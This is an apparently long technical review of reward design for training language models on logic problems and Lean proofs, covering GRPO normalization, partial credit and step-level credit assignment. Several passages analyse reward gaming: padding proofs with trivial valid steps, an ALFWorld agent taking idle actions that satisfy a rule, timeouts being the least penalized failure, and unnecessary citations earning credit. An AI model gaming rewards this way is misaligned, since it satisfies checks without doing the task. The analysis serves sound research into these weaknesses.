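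| Partial credit | Verified, Group A | Right but unverified, Group A | Right but unverified, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.63 | −0.33 | +0.38 |
| 0.2 | +2.57 | −0.17 | +0.71 |
| 0.3 | +2.44 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | +1.97 | +0.33 | +0.77 |
| 0.7 | +1.43 | +0.57 | +0.77 |
| 1.0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

The amount of partial credit matters a good deal when the group contains a verified response. In a group without one, any value from 0.2 to 1.0 has nearly the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the difference. Setting the partial credit to 0.1 weakens the effect in Group B, but a right answer without a proof then earns no more than a wrong one.

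*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a reward for answers alone already favours correct reasoning, which would make Group B less worrying than it looks. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so over many groups it should receive higher advantages on average, even though the reward never depends on the steps.

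How strong this effect is depends on how often unsound reasoning gets the answer right. In the final-answer baseline of Chen and colleagues, 91.3% of responses to hard ProverQA problems were right, but only 22.0% were both right and judged sound. Even if every sound response was right, about 89% of the unsound ones must have been right too. Sound reasoning would then have received an average final-answer reward of 1.0 and unsound reasoning about 0.90, so the implicit incentive to reason soundly was small. If the checker's verdicts matched the language model's, the ladder would give 1.0 and about 0.28. The incentive from the final-answer reward was no larger on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the same calculation implies that about 89% of unsound responses were right with eight islanders and about 99% with two to four. An eight-islander puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing cannot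 explain the 89%.

### When only a small reward varies

If all eight responses earn 0.3, the model learns nothing from the problem. Such uniform groups are common even when the reward is simply 1 or 0 for the answer. Using recorded success rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of eight-response groups would be all correct or all incorrect under this reward.

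The ladder provides a training signal in some of these groups. If every answer is right and each response has a 10% chance of full verification, the ladder gives a signal in 57% of groups, while a final-answer reward gives none in any. The ladder's reward then has only two values, 1.0 and 0.3, so results for right-or-wrong rewards apply directly. Bay and Yearick calculate that for an outcome with a 5% chance, groups of eight give on average only 54% of the update that very large groups would give. Reaching 95% takes 69 responses per problem. Rare proofs therefore provide little training signal even when the reward for them is large.

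Small rewards can have the opposite problem. In Group C, one response is wrong but well formatted and earns 0.1, and the other seven are malformed and earn 0. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the formatted response gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the formatted response had earned 1.0 instead, the advantages would be the same.

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, because it scales the differences from the mean and the standard deviation equally. A format reward of 0.1 therefore has a small effect only in groups where a larger reward also varies. The formatted response in Group C gets a higher advantage (+2.65) than the fully verified response in Group A (+2.44). This is useful early in training, but on problems that remain too hard for the model, a well-formatted wrong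 answer can count as much as a proof does on other problems.

The same cancellation affects Liu and Xie's answer gate, which lets a response with a wrong answer keep a quarter of its points for working code. They intended this to preserve a signal in groups where every answer is wrong. It does, but if only the code points vary in such a group, keeping a quarter, a half or a hundredth of them gives the same total-reward advantages. Even a hundredth is enough because their program treats rewards as equal only when the standard deviation is below 0.00000001. The fraction matters in groups with both right and wrong answers, and in groups where other points also vary.

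When two responses are compared, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their rewards are on the ladder. The advantages are the same for a verified response paired with an unverified one, a right but unverified response paired with a wrong one, and a well-formatted wrong answer paired with a malformed one. In their work on GDPO, Liu and colleagues describe this as different reward combinations collapsing into identical advantages.

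### Removing the division

The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They regard the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard questions as a bias, a concern unrelated to partial credit.

Bay and Yearick derive the exact size of the effect for a reward of 1 or 0. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the update moves the model toward the average right response and away from the average wrong one, multiplied by a factor that depends on the method. If a success earns $a$ instead of 1, the factors become

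$$\text{with division: } \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{without division: } a\,\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

The factor depends on the reward $a$ only in the version without division. With one success in eight, the factor with division is 0.33 for any $a$. Without division, it shrinks in proportion to the reward, from 0.109 when a success earns 1.0 to 0.0109 when it earns 0.1.

Another remedy, GDPO, normalizes each kind of reward separately and then takes a weighted sum of the results. The ladder can be split into 0.1 for the format, another 0.2 for a right answer, and another 0.7 for full verification. The next table applies all three methods to the earlier groups. The columns are on different scales, but a change of learning rate can offset that, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

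| Response | GRPO | No division | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Group A | +2.44 | +0.70 | +2.04 |
| Right but unverified, Group A | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Right but unverified, Group B | +0.75 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Only well-formatted response, Group C | +2.65 | +0.09 | +0.26 |

Under GRPO, an unproved answer in Group B gets about a third of the advantage that a verified answer gets in Group A. Without the division it gets an eighth, and with separate normalization about a tenth. Both remedies also reduce the lone formatted response's advantage to about an eighth of the verified answer's. The unproved answer's advantage in Group B stays positive under both, so unproved reasoning still becomes more likely, because the group contains no better answer to compare it with.

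On paper, both remedies suit a developer who chose the ladder's values with care. The experiments are less encouraging about simply removing the division. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with up to 1 point for the format and between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the calls. They averaged the results over five runs:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
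|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as well but never learned the format. This is roughly what we would expect when one reward is much smaller than the other. It does not explain why the model ended below its starting point of 4.7%, since even a weak format reward should push upward. Perhaps badly formatted responses happened to contain better tool calls, so the larger reward favoured them. A similar failure would be serious for a step check, because none of the model's steps could be verified if it stopped following the format.

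Where rewards are only 1 or 0, removing the division has made little difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 23.40% with it and 23.50% without it on four sets of competition mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares variants of GRPO on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard method reached 52.6%. The average gap between the methods is smaller than the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. These results are compatible with the tool-calling experiment, because the division changes only how much each problem counts when there is a single right-or-wrong reward, but also changes how much each reward counts when there are several of different sizes.

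### Can a model get stuck on partial credit?

A model that reliably gets 0.3 for unproved right answers might stop attempting proofs. As these answers become more common, more groups consist entirely of them, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If each response has a 1% chance of being fully verified, 92% of groups contain no verified response.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies a close analogue, in which an output has to satisfy two constraints. It compares a reward that gives 0.5 for each constraint satisfied with one that gives 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Its analysis suggests that partial rewards can make training stall on outputs that satisfy only one constraint when the model is noticeably more likely to produce those than fully right ones. But in some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model learned both quickly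 with partial rewards, even when training with the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Reasoning with step checks fits both descriptions. Right answers without proofs are far more common than right answers with them, and an answer is much easier to get than a proof. By analogy, either outcome is therefore possible, and experiments are needed to find out which one occurs.

Chen and colleagues' failed attempt to train a model to write complete Lean proofs comes closest to such an experiment. It used the same rewards and training procedure as PRoSFI and changed only what the model had to write. On hard ProverQA problems, the trained model gave the right answer 92.3% of the time but received the full reward only 13.8% of the time. Nearly four in five responses therefore received a reward of 0.3.

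The partial credit probably wasn't the main cause. Those percentages imply an average reward of about 0.38, which is above 0.3, so unproved answers would have had a negative advantage in a typical group. On problems where the model never completed a proof, they would still have had a positive or zero advantage. More importantly, the same 0.3 did not prevent the model from learning to write structured step lists, which are much easier to produce. The more likely cause is that the model could rarely write a working Lean proof. A run with 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3 would test this more directly, and each run would have taken only about 14 hours on eight processors.

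### Crediting all steps or a share of them

The ladder gives the same 0.3 to a proof with one bad step in twenty and to one with nineteen. This matters more as proofs get longer. If each step passes with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass falls quickly:

| Steps | All pass (%) | At least one of eight responses passes completely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 97 |
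| 20 | 12 | 65 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 11 |

Sampling eight responses offsets much of the difficulty for proofs of ten or twenty steps, but not for proofs of forty. Each step would need a pass rate of about 96.6% for half of all twenty-step proofs to pass.

Proportional credit, which rewards the share of steps that pass, avoids this cliff. A 40-step proof with 36 valid steps earns 90% of the step credit, and one with 37 earns more. Groups in which all responses get the same reward also become rarer, because long proofs seldom have exactly the same share of valid steps.

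But GRPO can then magnify tiny differences. Suppose all eight responses have the right answer and ten steps each, with nine valid steps in seven of them and eight in the other. The response with eight valid steps gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if it had failed completely and the others had fully succeeded. If the extra failure was a translation error, training pushes strongly against reasoning that was as good as the rest. All-or-nothing credit would have given all eight responses 0.3 and left the model unchanged. Removing the division by the standard deviation helps here as well, because the difference in advantage would be only a tenth of the maximum step credit.

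GRPO also magnifies the gain from padding, a weakness of proportional credit and of any other average. Suppose all eight responses have six valid steps out of eight (75%), and one of them adds eight trivial but valid steps, bringing it to 14 out of 16 (88%). The padded response gets an advantage of +2.65. Once all the responses are padded to the same degree, a response can gain again by adding more padding. Under all-or-nothing credit, padding doesn't help because the invalid steps still fail.

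GRPO as usually implemented slightly discourages padding. It averages the objective over a response's tokens, so a long response with a positive advantage gets less reinforcement per token than a short one with the same advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues treat this as another bias, partly because it also reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers, and Dr. GRPO removes it. A developer who combines Dr. GRPO with proportional credit therefore loses this small protection against padding.

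So far this is only arithmetic, but a related effect has appeared in training. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one version, a simple rule rewarded any action that had an effect. The agent soon took fewer actions without effect, as intended, but it also looked around, examined objects and checked its inventory more often, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The rule helped at the tenth round of training, but the agent's success rate then fell below that of plain GRPO. When a learned model scored actions by their usefulness instead, such idle actions fell from 23% of all steps to 3%. Each version had only one training run, and household tasks are not logic, but a solver that accepts every valid step can also reward steps that don't advance the solution.

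Developers can refuse credit for steps that add nothing, as Zhang and colleagues do with their progress check and SPRING does with its novelty test. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes another method for learned graders, PURE, which scores reasoning by its worst step instead of adding up the step scores, so good steps can't offset a bad one. The paper reports performance comparable to or better than recent replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with about three times the efficiency. If a solver passed or failed each step, PURE would give credit only when every step passed.

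### Logic-Verified GRPO and unprovable statements

*Logic-Verified GRPO*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, used the formal checker Z3 to verify each step of a response independently and gave credit in proportion to the steps that passed. The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the problems came from FOLIO and from ProntoQA, a machine-generated set of logic problems.

Both this reward and a reward for the answer alone raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points over the untrained model. The difference appeared on problems whose right answer is "Unknown", because the premises neither prove nor refute the statement:

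| Model | Right on "Unknown" problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.7 |
| GRPO, answer only | 38.9 |
| GRPO, proportional Z3 credit | 55.6 |

The paper interprets this as better calibration and suggests that graded rewards teach a model to distinguish "valid proof found" from "no valid derivation exists". This is plausible because a model that claims to have proved an unprovable statement must include at least one invalid step, so under step credit it loses points for that step as well as for the wrong answer. The decline under the answer-only reward is also consistent with *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), which describes worsening calibration as a frequent result of training on correctness alone.

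The evidence is thin. The smallest number of problems that fits all three percentages is 36, with 15, 14 and 20 right answers. If the test had 36 problems, the answer-only model got one fewer right and the Z3 model got five more, differences that chance could easily explain. The result would be firmer if the number of problems was a larger multiple of 36. "Calibration" also usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but these figures measure how often it recognizes one type of answer. A model that answered "Unknown" more often would score higher on them too, but it would make mistakes on statements that can be proved or refuted.

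The many errors in FOLIO's formulas are a further complication. A mistranslated premise can keep Z3 from proving a statement that should be provable, so "Unknown" problems are especially sensitive to translation. The experiment also compares proportional credit with no step credit, not with an all-or-nothing step reward, so it cannot show that proportional grading, rather than step checking itself, made the difference.

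*Rubric as Reward* comes closer to testing how the credit is divided. It trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with five different rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems from FOLIO and ProntoQA. The best reward gave separate weights to the correct answer, the steps that Z3 verified and the format. The model trained with it reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points (11 problems) above the baseline. The paper reports that this reward also beat a single composite score built from the same checks, and concludes that a reward's structure matters independently of its content. Under ordinary GRPO, however, only the total reward enters the advantage. If the criteria are added up, splitting them can help only by changing the totals, for example by adding levels or altering the weights. In the study, training also raised scores on the criteria a program could check but lowered scores for using the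 premises and for completeness, which no program checked.

GRPO can improve a model even when the reward carries no information, so a small gain over an untrained model may not come from what the reward measures. *VeriLogic* includes a control with random rewards. Translating problems into formal notation brought Qwen3-8B to an average of 90.00% on six datasets, and GRPO with a real reward raised that to 92.70%. With random rewards the model still reached 91.94%, so only 0.76 of the 2.70 points came from the content of the reward. For the same reason, the answer-only model in *Logic-Verified GRPO* is a better comparison than the untrained one. A version that assigned the same proportional credit to steps at random would show how much of the gain on "Unknown" problems depends on Z3's verdicts.

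## Giving credit to the steps that earned it

Under GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if the reward includes step checks. Suppose all eight responses to a problem have the right answer. Two are fully verified and earn 1.0, and six contain an unverified step and earn 0.3. Each of the six gets an advantage of −0.58, so if one of them has nine sound steps and one bad one, training makes all ten steps less likely.

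In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues describe the same problem with outcome rewards, which fail to credit correct steps in partly correct solutions. Some of the error cancels out over many responses, but the model then needs more samples to learn which steps matter. Training also still reinforces a bad step that usually accompanies right answers.

DeepSeekMath's process supervision adds the rewards for later steps to each step's own reward. *Stop Summation* identifies such summing as the main reason that models exploit learned step graders, because it drives them toward steps with high scores. Three methods from 2026 instead credit each step or line of argument separately, without adding later rewards.

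### Crediting single commands in a Lean proof

A Lean proof is usually a list of tactics, which are commands that each change what remains to be proved, so Lean can report which tactic failed. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these reports to train two 7-billion-parameter models that write Lean proofs without English reasoning. The training set has 10,000 theorems, and each model writes four proofs per theorem.

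Lean runs the tactics and records the position of every error. A tactic without an error is locally sound, meaning it does something legitimate to the current goal, even if the proof is never completed. A program then finds the first tactic with an error, in the order the model wrote them. It treats all later tactics as failed too, even where Lean reported no error, because the model wrote them as the continuation of an already broken proof. This rule is stricter than Lean. For example, when a tactic splits a goal into two parts, the proof of the second part can be sound even though the first part failed.

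Each tactic $k$ gets a value:

$$\varphi_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{Lean accepts the whole proof} \\ -0.05 & \text{the proof fails, and } k \text{ comes before the first error} \\ -0.10 & \text{the proof fails, and } k \text{ is the first error or comes after it} \end{cases}$$

In a failed proof of five tactics with an error in the third, the values are −0.05, −0.05, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10. The method subtracts the share of the four proofs that Lean accepted from each value, so it penalizes failures more on easy theorems. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage only at each tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which largely determines what the rest of the tactic can do.

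The next table works out the resulting advantages for two groups of four proofs.

| Token | One proof accepted | No proof accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic, accepted proof | +2.48 | none |
| Any other token, accepted proof | +1.73 | none |
| First token of a tactic before the error, failed proof | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of a tactic at or after the error, failed proof | −0.93 | −0.10 |
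| Any other token, failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

A sound tactic in a failed proof therefore still gets a negative advantage, only 0.05 closer to zero than a failed tactic's. Most of the added term duplicates the signal from whether the whole proof succeeded, with extra weight on the first tokens. Lean's step-by-step information matters most when all four proofs fail, because ordinary GRPO then gives no signal.

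Kim and Yun tested the models on MiniF2F, which contains competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics. Each figure below is the percentage of theorems proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Model and training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, no further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| STP-Lean, outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
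| STP-Lean, outcome and tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, no further training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, outcome and tactics | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Tactic credit beats outcome-only training by 0.4 to 1.4 points in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, the two methods score the same, slightly below the starting point. The differences are small. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, so 1.3 points is about three problems, and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point.

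Several variants of the STP-Lean run help to explain the gains:

| Variant | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Same value (−0.10) for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Value of −0.50 from the first error onward | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| Later tactics do not inherit the failure | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
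| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Credit on the last token of a tactic | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Values summed over later tactics | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

The most revealing variant gives all tactics in failed proofs the same value. Its tactic values depend only on whether the whole proof succeeded, so it ignores Lean's verdicts on single tactics. It still does about as well as the full method on MiniF2F, better with 32 attempts and worse with 64. Most of the gain there seems to come from putting extra weight on the tokens that choose a tactic, rather than from knowing which tactics are sound. On ProofNet, Lean's verdicts on single tactics may add about a point, but making the penalty for failed tactics five times as large did not increase that benefit.

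The reward values also make a timeout the least penalized failure on a theorem that the model never proves. A proof that exceeds Lean's 15-second limit gets 0 for the outcome and 0 for its tactics, whereas a sound tactic gets −0.05 in a proof that fails within the limit. Average proof length stayed stable in training, so there is no clear sign that the models exploited this incentive, although a short proof can also take Lean a long time to check.

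Kim and Yun acknowledge another weakness, that locally sound tactics can be useless. Their example is a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about finding all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle unknown functions. Only the call to `omega` got the value for a failed tactic. The nine substitutions didn't help, but they got the milder −0.05 because they were sound. In an accepted proof, even useless tactics get the full value of 1.

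### Crediting only the steps that support the answer

Proof-R1, Zhang and colleagues' method, separates sound steps from useful ones. As in the soundness theorem, a program traces the citations back from the answer to find everything the answer depends on, a set Zhang and colleagues call the answer-supporting dependency closure. Only steps in this set receive credit for the final answer.

A five-step solution to the Hattie problem illustrates this. As before, `h3` is the fact that she has moral courage, `h4` is the general rule about courage, and `h1` is the rule about respect.

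| Step | Cites | Conclusion | Supports the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s1` | `h4` | if Hattie has courage, she stands up for her principles | yes |
| `s2` | `s1`, `h3` | Hattie stands up for her principles | yes |
| `s3` | `h4` | if Candy has courage, she stands up for her principles | no |
| `s4` | `s2`, `h1` | Hattie gains respect | yes |
| `s5` | `s4` | the chosen answer: it is false that Hattie does not gain respect | yes |

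```text
h4 --> s1 --+
            +--> s2 --+
h3 ---------+         +--> s4 --> s5 (answer)
h1 -------------------+

h4 --> s3   (no later step cites s3)
```

The program starts from `s5` and reaches `s4`, then `s2` and `h1`, then `s1` and `h3`, and finally `h4`. It never reaches `s3`, which is valid but concerns the wrong woman.

Every step also has its value from the four checks: 0 (malformed), 0.1 (not entailed), 0.3 (entailed, but fails the rule or progress check) or 1.0 (passes all four). The advantage of step $t$ combines this value with the result for the answer:

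$$A_t = 3\,(R_t - b_\rho) + m_t\,\hat{A}$$

Here $R_t$ is the step's value, and the baseline $b_\rho$ is the running average of these values for the inference rule $\rho$ named in the step. $\hat{A}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, and $m_t$ is 1 if the step supports the answer and 0 otherwise. The settings also list a validity weight of 1 instead of 3 for the last step, which only links the conclusion to an answer option.

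Each rule's baseline starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward the latest average at each update. Without separate baselines, a model could raise its score by favouring easy rules. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* describes the same danger for agents. When training compares a step with all steps in a group, it favours any kind of action that scores above average, in every situation. Zhang and colleagues found that at training step 100, the rule-specific average predicted step values with an error of 0.18, versus 0.24 for a single overall average.

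They also keep the baseline between 0.3 and 0.7, so a fully verified step always gets a positive validity term and a step that scores 0.3 never does, unlike some responses that score 0.3 in PRoSFI.

The next table shows the combined advantages when the baseline is 0.5 and half of the eight responses have the right answer. GRPO with a final-answer reward would give every step in a response +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

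| Step | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified, supports the answer | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Fully verified, unused | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Entailed but names the wrong rule, supports the answer | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Not entailed, supports the answer | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Not entailed, unused | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Training can now make a sound step more likely even when the answer is wrong, and a bad step less likely even when the answer is right. But the second effect depends on the difficulty of the problem. If only one of the eight responses is right, $\hat{A}$ is +2.65, so a step that is not entailed but supports the right answer gets an advantage of +1.45. With this baseline, such a step gets a positive advantage whenever three or fewer of the eight answers are right. On hard problems, the method can therefore reinforce the lucky mistakes it should discourage.

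The table also shows that unused steps still earn reward. `s3` gets +1.5 for being valid and new, although it contributes nothing to the answer. A model could also get answer credit for `s3` by citing it unnecessarily in `s4`, because the closure is based on the model's citations, whether or not the proof needs them. The entailment check would still pass, since a conclusion that follows from two statements also follows from those two and a third.

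The English reasoning before the step list earns no direct reward, either for valid steps or for a correct answer, because Proof-R1 divides each step's advantage evenly among that step's tokens and gives all other tokens none. This may be why Proof-R1 training left the average response of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at about 355 tokens, while GRPO lengthened it to 836 and PRoSFI to 646. The prose can still change, because the same network writes both parts, but Proof-R1 mainly trains the model to write a valid list.

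#### What each signal adds

Zhang and colleagues removed each signal in turn and tested two models on the hard part of ProverQA:

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Step verification rate (%) | Rule verification rate (%) | Length deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no validity signal | 37.86 | 40.16 | 11.65 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no answer-support signal | 41.37 | 44.18 | 16.69 | 1.34 |
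| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both | 44.89 | 58.74 | 19.38 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, no validity signal | 90.28 | 82.52 | 57.73 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, no answer-support signal | 89.61 | 93.55 | 85.71 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 92.63 | 93.55 | 90.22 | 0.36 |

The full method is best in every column except Qwen3-8B's step verification rate, where it ties. The validity signal matters most for the steps of Qwen3-8B, the stronger model. Without it, the share of steps that correctly applied the rule they named was 32 points lower. For the weaker model, the two signals seem to depend on each other, since removing either one lowered the step verification rate by more than 14 points.

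The paper suggests that weaker models benefit more from the validity signal and stronger models from the answer-support signal, because the two incomplete versions swap order in the accuracy column. The evidence for this reversal is weak. The percentages fit 199 problems with three responses each, so the difference between 90.28% and 89.61% on Qwen3-8B is four responses out of 597.

The paper also does not specify whether the version without the answer-support signal gave answer credit to all steps or removed it. If it removed the credit, the comparison shows that rewarding the answer helps, but not that restricting the credit to supporting steps does.

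The length deviation does not settle this either. It is the average absolute logarithm of the ratio of the model's proof length to the reference proof's length. A value of 1.34 means the lengths typically differ by a factor of 3.8, and 1.05 means a factor of 2.9. But the measure counts only the conclusions that support the answer, so adding ten unused steps would not change it. Counting unused steps before and after training would be a more direct test.

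#### When the two signals conflict

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the two signals affect the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed each signal's gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases that signal's objective fastest. When the two gradients are 90° apart, a small step along one has no effect on the other objective, and at larger angles it makes the other objective worse. The angle was about 97° in the early layers (0 to 8) and 127° in the last layer.

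So the signals are almost independent in the early layers and partly opposed near the output. This fits the table of advantages, where a bad step in a right response gets a negative validity term and a positive answer term, and a sound step in a wrong response gets the reverse. It also confirms that validity and answer support are different training targets, at least for this model.

The paper presents the combined update as a resolution of this conflict because it lies within 90° of the validity gradient in all 196 parameter blocks and of the answer-support gradient in 195. The choice of weights almost guarantees this result. The weighted validity gradient was 1.14 times as long as the answer-support gradient overall, and the sum of two vectors with that ratio lies within 90° of both unless the angle between them exceeds about 151°. If the same ratio holds in the last layer, the conflict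 still makes the combined update there about a third shorter than it would be if the two gradients were independent.

### Separate lines of argument for "true", "false" and "unknown"

*VeriLogic*, from November 2026, assigns credit to larger parts of a response. Each problem asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, which are already available as Lean formulas. The model must consider all three possibilities in a fixed order:

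- The positive path argues that the statement is true and may include a Lean proof of it.
- The negative path argues that the statement is false and may include a Lean proof of its negation.
- The unknown path discusses whether the premises settle the question at all, and has no proof.

Each path ends in a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported", and the model then gives its final answer. The unknown path has no proof because failing to prove a statement does not show that it is unprovable.

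The global reward is a weighted sum of two scores, one for the right answer and one for the required format. The method normalizes it within the group as GRPO does and applies the advantage to all tokens. Each path also has a local reward:

$$R_{\text{local}} = \lambda_p R_{\text{path}} + \lambda_v R_{\text{ver}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}$$

$R_{\text{path}}$ is 1 if the path's verdict matches the answer key. $R_{\text{ver}}$ is 1 if Lean accepts the path's proof, and the unknown path omits this term. $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the verdict agrees with both the final answer and the proof's result. The paper does not state the weights.

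Suppose the statement is true, the model answers "true", and its positive path has the verdict "supported" but contains a proof that Lean rejects. The path earns $R_{\text{path}} = 1$ for the right verdict, but $R_{\text{ver}} = 0$ and $R_{\text{cons}} = 0$ because the proof does not back up that verdict. If the other two paths have the verdict "unsupported" and contain no proof, they earn full points for correctness and consistency.

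The method compares each path's local reward only with the rewards for the same path in the other responses. It then adds the resulting advantage only to that path's tokens. In this example, the positive path's tokens would get a lower advantage than they would with a valid proof, while the other paths would be unaffected.

Lean contributes less to these rewards than the design might suggest. If the premises are consistent, they cannot prove both a statement and its negation, so Lean can accept a proof in at most one of the three paths, and in none when the right answer is "unknown". The local reward then mainly measures whether the verdicts match the answer key and the final answer. Nothing checks the English argument in each path.

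#### How much the full system gains

The main results are average accuracies on six datasets, including ProverQA, FOLIO and LogiQA. The strongest alternative is LogicReward for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a method called Logical Phase Transitions for Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Untrained (%) | GRPO (%) | Strongest alternative (%) | Full VeriLogic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.00 | 92.70 | 94.70 | 96.53 |
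| Qwen3-4B | 76.70 | 81.03 | 84.06 | 90.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.50 | 61.06 | 62.39 | 67.39 |

The full system also repairs proofs during the test. If Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and the remaining goals, and may try up to three more times. For Qwen3-8B, training with local credit but without these repairs reached 93.67%, about a point below LogicReward. Without any reinforcement learning, repairs raised the model's score from 90.00% to 92.64%. The full system's lead over the strongest alternative on Qwen3-8B therefore depends on help from Lean at test time.

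The benefit also shrinks when the model has to answer immediately, without writing the three paths. In that setting, Qwen3-8B reached 73.61% with VeriLogic and 72.44% with GRPO.

#### What happens when credit goes to the wrong place

The most useful experiment for credit assignment keeps the local rewards the same but changes which tokens receive them. All versions use Qwen3-8B with the same output format and training budget.

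| Destination of the local advantages | Average accuracy (%) | Difference from global reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (global reward alone) | 92.70 | |
| Each to its own path | 93.67 | +0.97 |
| Each to the whole response | 90.76 | −1.94 |
| Each to a random span of the same length | 86.86 | −5.84 |
| Positive and negative paths swapped | 72.75 | −19.95 |

Correct routing added about one percentage point of accuracy, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test problems. That is only slightly more than the gap between GRPO with a real reward and GRPO with random rewards in the same project. Every form of misplaced credit lowered accuracy by more than correct routing raised it. Random spans and swapped paths left the model less accurate than it was before training.

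Swapping probably does the most harm because its errors are systematic. If a response has an unusually good positive path, training reinforces its negative path instead, whatever it contains. With random spans, some of the credit still goes to the right tokens, and many of the errors point in different directions.

The drop in performance from spreading credit over the whole response is harder to explain, since GRPO also treats all tokens alike. Perhaps the three local advantages together outweigh the global one. For example, a response to a true statement might correctly reject "false" but still choose "unknown". If its negative path is better than average, this version reinforces every token in the response, including the wrong answer.

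Kim and Yun found a milder version of this effect in Lean proofs. With 64 attempts on ProofNet, STP-Lean proved 19.0% of the theorems after outcome-only training, but only 17.7% after training that put each tactic's credit on its last token. The position of the credit mattered even though it always stayed within the right tactic.

Credit could also realistically be misplaced in systems without an obvious bug. A program may mark the start of a step in the wrong place, or a translation error may make a solver reject a sound step and accept the bad one that follows. Such mistakes would affect only some steps, so the losses should be much smaller than in these deliberate tests. But correct routing gains so little here that even a modest error rate might cancel the gain. An experiment that misroutes 5% or 10% of the credit would show how much error a step-level reward can tolerate.

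VeriLogic's accuracy figures all measure final answers. They show that correctly placed credit helps the model choose between "true", "false" and "unknown", but not that it makes the model's arguments more valid. In a separate analysis of the repairs, Lean accepted 42.3% of the proofs at first and 76.4% after the last round, both well below the accuracy of the answers. The paper does not compare these rates across the routing methods, so the one-point gain could come from better proofs or only from better answers.

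## Rewards when the whole output is a formal proof or program

When a model's whole output is a formal proof, the outcome reward is itself a test of validity. A model cannot earn it with invalid steps, because Lean would reject the proof. The same holds for verified programs, where a checker tests whether the code meets its formal specification.

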